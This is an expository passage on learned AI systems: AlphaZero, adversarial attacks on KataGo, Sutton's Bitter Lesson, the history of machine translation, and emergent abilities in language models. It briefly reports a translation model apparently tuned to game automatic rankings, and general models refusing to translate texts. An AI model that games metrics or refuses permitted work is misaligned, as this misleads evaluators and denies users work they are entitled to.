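AlphaGo first learned from human games. In 2017 DeepMind trained programs without them, first for Go alone and then with AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. AlphaZero started with the rules and a single network with random weights. It played against itself, using a tree search to choose each move, and then trained the network to predict both which moves the search had visited most and who had won. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better training examples.

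In a 1,000-game chess match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. Grandmasters were struck by how readily it gave up pieces for long-term pressure, which nobody had programmed it to do.

In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn what AlphaZero had learned. They compared the network's internal values for lines of play that its search selected with those for lines it rejected, and looked for directions in these values that separated the two. They kept a direction as a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero improved by training on examples of it and if it was rare in human games. Four leading grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and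 tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles.

Four people are too few to measure the effect, and practice may account for some of it. Still, the result means that at least part of a learned representation can be made usable by people, which the builders of the pneumonia network never managed. However, the grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut's team could not simply write the concepts down as rules.

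### Beating KataGo with bad moves

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play in much the same way and plays better than any person. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent played millions of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

The first version of the attack on KataGo won by exploiting a technicality in the scoring rules, and Go players objected that this was hardly a defeat. The second version won without the technicality. It lets KataGo connect its stones into a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million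 positions per move. Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program because it otherwise plays badly.

People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs. The weakness resembles the adversarial images that fooled many networks at once, but it is harder to attribute to details people can't see, because every stone is visible and a beginner can count the ring's remaining empty points.

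In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. After each one, they trained a new attacker against the repaired program:

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions with rings, which KataGo's developers had added | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer, in place of a convolutional one | 78% |

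The repaired programs mostly withstood the attacks they had trained on, but the new attackers usually won with variations on the ring. So the programs had learned to recognise particular rings, but not the general rule that a surrounded group can die whatever its shape. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines of code, and a conventional search that went far enough ahead would find the capture. KataGo's search tended not to explore the moves leading to it, because the network guiding the search rated the group as safe.

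### The Bitter Lesson

The two matches are central to a broader argument about how to build intelligent machines. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton claimed that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his account, researchers add what they know about a field, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but as computers get cheaper, someone overtakes them with search or learning on a larger scale. He advised people to build in only methods for making discoveries, rather than what humans have already discovered.

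Deep Blue is an awkward example for Sutton. Hassabis describes it as rules distilled from grandmasters plus brute-force search, and Avigad counts its victory as a landmark for symbolic AI. Friedel even gave the hand-written knowledge most of the credit. Collins offers the best answer on Sutton's behalf, arguing that a few years later, faster hardware would have beaten Kasparov with a far less carefully tuned program. If he is right, the hand-written knowledge only made the win come sooner.

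Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the layout of image networks, including their shared filters, so the networks still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. The psychologist Gary Marcus had made a similar case about AlphaZero in 2018, noting that its tree search, the rules of the game and the network's convolutional structure were all built in rather than learned. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, added that games are a special case because a program can generate unlimited data from the rules. A hospital has no such rules from which to generate patient data.

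Measurements from Go support Marcus on the importance of search. DeepMind rated the full version of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned without human games, at 5,185 on the Elo scale and its network without search at 3,055. At that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, found that better design, including some features specific to Go, cut the computation needed to about a fiftieth of what a similar program used.

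Sutton can accept both findings, because he names search as one of the two methods that scale. The disagreement is over whether tree search counts as a general method or as knowledge about games, since it requires information about which moves are possible, what each one leads to and who has won. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) weakened the case for calling it game knowledge by learning its own model of what its moves would lead to. It matched AlphaZero at chess and Go, but people still supplied the search procedure.

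In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level in fast online games without any search. But it had learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish had already used search to label every position.

Stockfish now combines a learned evaluation with a search written by programmers. It added a small neural network to its evaluation in 2020 and in 2023 dropped the last of its hand-written evaluation, which held the kind of knowledge Benjamin had given Deep Blue. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, still relies on alpha-beta search with many refinements by human programmers.

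The argument has since moved to language models. Marcus wrote in 2025 that the newest models had vindicated hybrid systems, which combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, because the models did much better when they could write and run code. In mathematics, Avigad cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a conventional program check every step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. Mathematics at that level therefore doesn't require a symbolic checker, though one can still catch errors that are easy to miss in a fluent proof.

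Sutton said in 2025 that language models were a doubtful example of his lesson because they depend heavily on human-written text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and had argued for the same approach in an essay with Sutton, left Google DeepMind early in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues it. AlphaZero could learn from experience because the rules determined who had won each game. For most work outside games, someone first has to decide what counts as success, and a program that learns from millions of attempts will find any mistake in that decision.

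## Machine translation: one task done by rules, statistics and neural networks

A game of Go has a winner, but two good translators seldom write the same page, so judging a translation is partly a matter of opinion. Translation still allows the closest comparison between the approaches, because people have built working systems with hand-written rules, with statistics and with deep networks. One short Russian sentence shows how each of them works:

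*Inzhener pishet ob ugle.*

The Russian sentence can mean either "The engineer is writing about coal" or "The engineer is writing about the angle". Russian has different words for coal and angle, but both take the form *ugle* in this grammatical case, so only the surrounding text can show which one the writer meant.

### Rules: Georgetown-IBM, ALPAC and SYSTRAN

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a program that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings and only six rules, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The rules swapped words, chose between meanings, and added or left out words, as Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported.

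The program chose between meanings using numbers attached to the dictionary entries. The preposition *o* (*ob* before a vowel) can mean "about" or "of", and its entry carried the number 141. Whenever the program came to a 141, it looked back for a 241 or a 242. It printed "about" if it found a 241 and "of" if it found a 242. The entry for *nauka*, "science", carried 242, so *nauka o* became "science of".

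If someone had added *pishet* ("writes") to the dictionary with the number 241, the program would have printed "writes about" for the test sentence. *Ugle* is harder to translate. The demonstration included the stem *ugl-*, and the program used the ending to select its meaning, translating *ugla* as "angle" and *uglya* as "coal". That rule doesn't work for the test sentence, where both words have the same ending. A linguist would have to set a default or write another rule, perhaps one that checks for mining terms nearby.

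The team had picked the sentences as well as the vocabulary, so the demonstration showed little about how well the program would translate other texts. Hutchins lists 65 sentences, and many are variations on a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal" and "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter". Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, nevertheless predicted that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He thought computers might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

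Twelve years later a committee known as ALPAC reported to the American agencies that paid for this research. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation and recommended spending the money on basic linguistics and on aids for human translators. Most American funding for translation programs then ended.

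Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown's later programs, founded SYSTRAN in 1968. The US Air Force began using the system for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission bought an English-French version a few years later. To translate Russian, SYSTRAN looked up every word, worked out its part of speech, marked subjects, verbs and objects, chose English equivalents and put them into English order. Its dictionaries eventually held hundreds of thousands of entries, including fixed expressions and meanings specific to particular fields. For the test sentence, it would print its dictionary's default meaning of *ugle*, unless the user had selected a glossary for a field such as geometry.

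The output was typically stilted, and words missing from the dictionary came through untranslated. These faults were easy to see, and a reader who knew the subject could often work out the meaning. That was good enough for an analyst deciding whether to have a Russian article properly translated. The rules were hard to maintain, as XCON's were, and each new language pair took a great deal of work.

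### Statistics: word alignment and phrases

In the late 1980s Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM stopped writing rules about language. They used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French, and let a program estimate how likely each word was to translate another. To translate a foreign sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

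P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the language model, which gives the probability that someone would write e in English at all. P(f | e) is the translation model, which gives the probability of the foreign sentence if e is what it means. By Bayes' rule, the e that maximises this product is also the most probable translation of f. With invented numbers, the test sentence works out as follows:

| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Product |
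|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer writes about coal | 0.02 | 6 × 10^−6 | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| The engineer writes about the angle | 0.03 | 2 × 10^−6 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| Engineer the writes coal about | 0.02 | 1 × 10^−10 | 2 × 10^−12 |

The translation model gives "angle" a slightly higher score, but the system chooses "coal" because people write about coal more often. The third candidate has the right words in the wrong order. A simple translation model that ignores word order scores it as highly as the first, but the language model scores it too low to be chosen.

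No one had marked which French word went with which English one in the parliamentary records. IBM's simplest model works this out by repeated guessing. Suppose the data consist of two pairs, *ob ugle* / "about coal" and *ob inzhenere* / "about engineer":

1. Start with every Russian word equally likely for every English word, at 1/3.
2. In each pair, split each Russian word between the two English words in proportion to the current probabilities. At first that means half each.
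3. Add up the shares. "About" collects 1 for *ob*, 1/2 for *ugle* and 1/2 for *inzhenere*, so the probability of *ob* given "about" rises to 1/2.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities. *Ugle* now goes two thirds to "coal" and one third to "about". The probability of *ob* given "about" rises to 0.6, and that of *ugle* given "coal" to 0.57.

Each further round brings both figures closer to 1. The word that appears in both pairs ends up matched with the English word that also appears in both.

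The estimates reflected the data faithfully, and this could make them surprising. In 1990 Brown's group reported that its program gave *bravo* as the French for "hear" with a probability of about 0.99. Members of the Canadian parliament call out "Hear, hear!" when they approve of a speech, and the translators had written "Bravo!". In the same paper, the group tested the system on 73 French sentences with a restricted vocabulary and judged 35 of the translations acceptable.

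Later systems translated short phrases instead of single words. A phrase table might pair *ob ugle naklona* with "about the angle of inclination", which resolves the ambiguity without any rule about geometry. But a phrase-based system translates each sentence separately, so it cannot use a clue that appears only in the previous sentence.

Word order was the typical weakness of phrase-based systems. The language model usually covered only about five words at a time, and searching for ways to move phrases over long distances took a lot of computation. German often puts a verb at the end of a clause, so a system could easily translate each piece of a sentence correctly but leave the pieces in an order that isn't English, as in this invented example: "I have the letter that you me yesterday sent have read".

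### Neural networks: encoder, decoder and attention

Training adjusts all the parts of a neural translator together, using sentences paired with their translations. The first successful neural translators, in 2014, had an encoder that turned the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a decoder that used the list to write the translation one word at a time. They translated long sentences less well, because a 50-word sentence had to fit into a list the same length as a five-word one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved this with a method called attention. Their encoder kept a separate list for each source word, and the decoder calculated how much weight to give each list before writing each new word.

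In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural one of this kind, starting with Chinese to English. Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported that it cut translation errors by an average of 60 per cent, a figure based on quality ratings rather than a count of errors. People who knew both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64, so the new system closed 60 per cent of the gap between the old system and human translators. For English to Spanish it closed 87 per cent. The raters saw isolated sentences, so the ratings did not reflect mistakes that only show up across a whole text.

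The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017, relies on attention throughout. Earlier networks passed information along the sentence word by word, whereas a transformer lets every word draw on every other word directly. It works like this:

1. Split the text into words or parts of words. Represent each piece by a list of numbers (512 in the standard version) and add numbers that encode its position.
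2. From each list, calculate three shorter ones with learned weights: a query, a key and a value.
3. To update a piece, multiply its query with the key of every piece, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one score per piece. Divide by the square root of the key's length to keep the scores moderate, and turn them into weights with the softmax function.
4. Add up all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Do this eight times in parallel with different learned weights, and pass the combined result through a small network.
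5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in six layers, each with its own weights.
6. The decoder works in the same way, but it draws on the pieces it has already written as well as on the encoder's results. Like any language model, it chooses one piece at a time, until it produces a marker for the end.

Steps 3 and 4 compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key.

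Suppose the text before the test sentence says that a roof is too steep. When the network updates *ugle*, the scores might be 3 for "steep", 1 for "engineer", 1 for *ugle* itself and 0 for *ob*. Softmax turns these into weights of 76, 10, 10 and 4 per cent. Suppose also that one of the numbers in the value for "steep" is 2 and tends to go with geometry, and that the other words have 0 in that place. The new list for *ugle* then has 0.76 × 2, or about 1.5, there, which makes "angle" more probable when the decoder reaches the word. In a real network the clue is usually spread over many numbers.

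Vaswani's team still trained its network on single sentences, so its input would not have included the roof. The network nevertheless scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-German test, about two points more than the best earlier systems. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

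### Fluent sentences that have nothing to do with the source

Neural systems rarely make grammatical errors in the language they write. Their worst errors are hallucinations, fluent sentences that the source does not support. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained phrase-based and neural systems on one kind of text and tested them on others. For the German sentence *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a neural system trained on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software manuals produced "Switches to paused". A phrase-based system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around", which is less fluent but safer because anyone can see that the translation failed.

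A phrase-based system must account for each source word exactly once, copying any word it cannot translate. A neural decoder does not have this constraint. It is a language model that also receives information about the source, so it can write a probable sentence even when that information is of little use.

How often a neural system hallucinates depends mostly on the text. Mathias Müller, Annette Rios and Rico Sennrich found in 2020 that a German-English system hallucinated in roughly a third of sentences from unfamiliar subject areas, but hardly ever on text like its training data. Phrase-based systems hallucinated much less often. Katherine Lee and colleagues had shown in 2018 that adding a single word to the source could cause a hallucination. When their network took the most probable word at each step, they found a word that had this effect for most of the test sentences. Systems also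 hallucinate more when their training data contains mismatched sentence pairs or few examples of a language.

A user who doesn't know the source language can't recognise a hallucination by reading the translation, so researchers have looked for automatic warning signs:

- **The system's own probabilities.** Nuno Guerreiro, Elena Voita and André Martins collected about 3,400 suspicious translations, had people label them, and compared detectors. A low average probability for the words of the output worked about as well as methods that had a correct translation to compare with.
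- **Dependence on the source.** David Dale and colleagues measured how far each output depended on the source sentence rather than on the words already written. For the most severe hallucinations this roughly doubled the accuracy of detection.
- **Similarity of meaning.** The same team got still better results from a separate network that compares the meaning of sentences in different languages.

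None of these methods catches everything, and they detect complete inventions better than a wrong number or a missing "not". Once a detector has flagged a sentence, the system can generate several alternatives and keep the one that scores best. Training can also reduce hallucinations. In 2025 Zilu Tang and colleagues trained a language model to favour sound translations over its own hallucinated ones and reported 96 per cent fewer hallucinations on average across five language pairs.

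### Translating between pairs that were not in the training data

In 2017 Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google published a neural system that translated many languages with a single network. They left the network's design almost unchanged, adding only a marker at the start of each source sentence to indicate the target language. One version learned from English-Portuguese and English-Spanish sentence pairs. It had never seen a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish translation, but it produced reasonable Spanish when given Portuguese with the Spanish marker, which was a welcome surprise.

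| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, by way of English | 28.99 |
| Two neural systems, by way of English | 30.91 |
| Neural system trained on this pair | 31.50 |
| One network, trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| One network, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| The same network after some extra training on Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

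A rule-based system without a Portuguese-Spanish dictionary, or a phrase-based one without a phrase table for the pair, would have had to translate through English. The network could translate directly because all the languages shared its weights. When Johnson's team plotted the network's internal values for sentences with the same meaning in English, Japanese and Korean, many lay close together. The decoder could then often work from a Portuguese sentence as it would from an English one.

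Still, translating directly was worse than translating through English, and Portuguese and Spanish are closely related. From Spanish to Japanese, a larger network scored 9.14 BLEU points directly and 18.00 through English. Later studies found that such systems often answer in the wrong language, usually English. In 2020 Biao Zhang and colleagues raised scores by about ten BLEU points by training the network on its own translations for the language pairs missing from its training data.

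Johnson's team also blended the markers for two languages. For some mixtures of Russian and Belarusian, the network produced Ukrainian, which it had also learned, even though nobody had programmed it to treat the three languages as related.

### General language models against dedicated systems

General language models, which are trained on all kinds of text and used for many tasks, now compete with systems built only for translation. The annual WMT conference tests both on new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) compared 60 systems in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Professional annotators marked the errors in about half of the language pairs. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in 14 pairs. The best system in the category for open models of up to 20 billion parameters was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model with 7 billion.

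Shy-hunyuan-MT had also come first in the automatic rankings for all but one pair, but human annotators placed it well below the leaders. Its developers had probably tuned it towards measures like those in the ranking, much as EURISKO's H59 had gained its rating by meeting the criterion without serving its purpose. The human reference translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs. For English to Icelandic, though, the human translation beat Gemini's by 20 points, so the results don't mean that machines have overtaken translators everywhere.

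The old boundaries between the approaches have mostly disappeared. In 2025, all but one of the outside teams used a language model. SYSTRAN entered a tuned version of EuroLLM, an open language model, which ranked between 13th and 16th at best. Rule-based systems are still used where there is little text to learn from. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an entry from Apertium, a rule-based system, for Northern Sami and English.

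Longer inputs also let models use clues from earlier in a text, such as the roof in the previous example. Kocmi and colleagues asked each general model to translate whole documents at once. GPT-4.1 did so for 97 per cent of the material and the small Llama 3.1 for 27 per cent. The models had to translate the rest paragraph by paragraph, again without the earlier clues.

For the 2026 test set, several developers used language models as judges. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, explains that the usual automatic measures no longer agree well with human ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, gives scores from two judging methods for its own translation model and many others:

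| System | Kind | Tencent's method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without reasoning | General | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | Translation only | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Index-Translate-35B-A3B | Translation only | 81.7 | 81.5 |
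| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

The large general models lead, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which came first under Tencent's method, was also one of that method's two judges. Under the second method, which uses a different judge, the top six score almost the same and Index-Translate overtakes Tencent's model. Microsoft's service is far behind under both methods. Hy-MT3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so a dedicated translation model can come close to the large general models with a fraction of the computation.

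Other automatic comparisons also ranked dedicated systems near the top. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) placed two of them, Wayfinder and Lumen, there alongside GPT-5.5. Wayfinder combines several models and checks the result, while *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes Lumen as a translation model with 14 billion parameters. FACET used no human labels for its ranking, so it is weaker evidence than the 2025 results.

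Human raters also have trouble separating the best systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's usual method found no significant differences among seven of eight systems, whereas a more detailed method distinguished seven groups. The systems made fewer accuracy errors than the human reference translations, but preserving the meaning is only part of a good translation, and different criteria gave different rankings.

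Accuracy is still a problem on everyday material. Tencent's previous model made at least one accuracy error in 56 per cent of 5,000 real-world samples and left out or added something in 21 per cent. *Hy-MT3* reports 74 per cent fewer omissions and additions, which would leave them in about 5 or 6 per cent of samples. These figures come from the company's own automatic judges.

General models can also fail by refusing to translate a text, which older translation systems could not do. A phrase-based system, for example, could only combine translations of the phrases in its input. The 2026 conference included a set of test cases for these refusals.

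## Large language models: abilities that nobody programmed

Developers first trained the general models that now lead in translation on a single task, predicting the next piece of text in web pages, books and computer code. The models developed the ability to translate, along with many others, during this training. Later training on instructions, rated answers and problems with checkable solutions turns such a model into an assistant and can strengthen its abilities considerably. But many abilities appear before that, without anyone writing a rule or choosing a feature for them.

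### What next-word prediction rewards

Ordinary text comes with its own answer key, because the correct prediction at any point is whatever the writer wrote next. Take this sentence:

*Anna had five eggs and broke two, so she was left with three.*

After the word "with", the network gives a probability to every piece of text on its list. The loss for this prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave "three". A probability of 0.1 means a loss of 2.30, 0.5 means 0.69 and 0.9 means 0.11. Backpropagation then changes all the weights slightly, so that "three" becomes more probable here and in similar places.

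Early in training, a network can lower this loss by giving high probabilities to common words such as "a" and "the". Later it can give higher probabilities to numbers, which often follow "left with" in stories like this one. But to give "three" a much higher probability than "two" or "four", and to do the same in thousands of sentences with other people, objects and numbers, it needs something that works like subtraction. Memorising the sentences would not be enough, since most occur only once.

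The same loss rewards very different abilities:

- After "The keys to the old cabinet", the word "are" is more likely than "is". The network predicts better if it uses "keys" and not the nearer word "cabinet".
- After an English sentence and the words "or, in French", the best prediction is a translation.
- In the last chapter of a detective story, the name after "The murderer was" depends on the plot.

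This explains why training can produce an ability that nobody asked for, but it doesn't let a developer predict which abilities will appear. Suppose one word in 100,000 depends on simple subtraction. If the probability the network gives the correct word rises from 0.1 to 1 in all of these cases, its average loss falls by 2.3 / 100,000, or 0.000023, which a developer who watches only the average would not notice.

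### Learning from examples in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 made one such ability famous. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left GPT-3's 175 billion weights alone and put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. One of their tests was to remove symbols that someone had inserted between the letters of a word. A short prompt of this kind could read:

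- c.h!a-i/r = chair
- w?a.t!e/r = water
- s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =

The correct continuation is "succession". In outline, a model can reach it like this:

1. The transformer takes in the prompt as a series of pieces.
2. At the last equals sign, attention gives weight to the earlier equals signs and to what came after them. Both times it was an ordinary word with the letters of that line in the same order.
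3. Later layers combine this pattern with the letters of the last line. The model might then give "succession" a probability of 0.6, "success" 0.3 and everything else 0.1.
4. The software picks a piece and adds it to the text. If it picks "success", the model can still give "ion" a high probability at the next step.

The probabilities are invented, and nobody has traced this exact prompt through GPT-3. But in 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified parts of small transformers that do much of step 2 by finding an earlier occurrence of the current piece and raising the probability of whatever followed it. These parts form fairly suddenly early in training, at the same time as the model gets better at using earlier text.

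GPT-3 got these shares of the words exactly right:

| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Restore a word whose letters have moved round in a circle | 4% | 22% | 38% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The failure in the last row is as striking as the success in the first, because a programmer can reverse a word with one line of code. GPT-3 receives text in pieces that average about 0.7 words, so it has no direct access to the letters. Inserted symbols probably help by splitting a word into single letters, whereas a word spelled backwards is split into unusual pieces.

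Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its arithmetic. It got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, but a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. The search covered only two ways of writing a problem, so it could have missed some, but memorised answers can hardly account for most of the score. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a 1.

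The team had expected larger models to be better at learning from prompts, since a smaller predecessor had already shown weak signs of this ability. They didn't settle whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The results with inserted symbols suggest that it learns, because such strings are rare in ordinary text, though the team couldn't rule out that some were in the training data.

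### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Also in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. When training data and computing time are not limiting factors, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so a tenfold increase in weights multiplies the loss by about 0.84. Developers can therefore fit the curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it.

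Customers want a model to do particular tasks and have little interest in its loss. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that a model's ability to do a particular task can change abruptly while its loss changes smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The paper compares this with weather forecasting, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

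They also stress that an ability can go unnoticed until someone gives the model the right input. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could steer it to any subject.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Some examples:

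| Ability | Model | Weights at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Doing better at mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

On the last of these, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown's team, which built GPT-3, wrongly suspected the model's design or its training on next-word prediction. Two years later, Google's PaLM succeeded with the same general design at three times the size.

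### Do all-or-nothing scores create the jump?

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, it gets a whole answer of L digits right with probability p^L. For a ten-digit answer this gives:

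| Probability per digit | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The last column improves steadily, but the middle one stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero, which looks like a complete lack of ability. As Schaeffer and colleagues concede, the digits are not independent, since a forgotten carry makes the next digit wrong, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

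Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 while a wrong option stays at 0.25, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smooth quantity crosses a fixed threshold and the score depends only on which side of the threshold the quantity is on.

Schaeffer and his co-authors retested GPT-3 models on two arithmetic tasks. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, relied on two scores, exact match and multiple choice. By choosing a strict enough score, they produced new "emergent" abilities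 in image networks.

This explains many of the curves and gives good reason to distrust a jump on a strict score. But a strict score is often what matters in practice, because a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. Wei's team had also noticed that the loss on correct answers improves while accuracy is still at chance, but they could not use this to predict when accuracy would rise. To predict the rise, a developer needs precise measurements on small models, and must first think to test the task.

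### Thresholds in the loss and luck between runs

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did about equally well on 12 tests if they had reached the same loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), all the models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

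The threshold remained for the two exams when Du and colleagues used smooth scores. One of these, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved a little before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models had learned anything. With four options, a model that assigns all its probability to a random option scores 1.5 on average, while a model that gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, although neither has any information about the answer. The value 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into pieces, so it can't serve as a general warning level.

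Chance during training can also produce a jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this with hundreds of random starting weights. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew.

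Developers of large models can usually afford only one training run per size. Suppose the probability of success is 0.2 for a small model, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. The single runs could easily be a failure, a failure and a success, which would look like a sudden new ability even though the probability rose steadily. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated runs split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring had not created it. As a shortcut for testing real language models, they gave two small ones new random weights in the top layer only and trained them further, 80 times per setting. The smaller model's runs again split into two groups, but it is unknown whether the largest models vary this much.

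Some abilities require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which needs a hidden layer. The retrieval result refutes the claim that every jump in ability is an illusion, but the task is artificial, so the abilities on Wei's list may not work the same way.

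*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. Havlík thinks much of this dispute is irrelevant to explaining the abilities, which would need the same explanation if developers had only ever built large models and nobody had seen small ones fail. He calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from the simple arithmetic of the units, so people have to train the network to find out what it can do. He compares this with cellular automata, grids of cells that follow a few simple rules, whose later states people can often find only by running them.

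Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. Havlík answers that the prompt is part of the network's activity, so it can't be a separate cause. His objection is fair, but Lu's account is useful because it reduces a long list of puzzling abilities to a few.

Havlík's definition is reasonable but includes almost everything. By this standard, AlexNet's ability to recognise elephants is emergent, although its builders aimed for it. The definition also covers cellular automata, which follow rules that people wrote, so it doesn't separate networks from rule-based programs. Turing's small, unpredictable program on the Manchester computer might qualify too. Nor does the definition help developers predict what the next model will be able to do.

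### What forecasters got right and wrong

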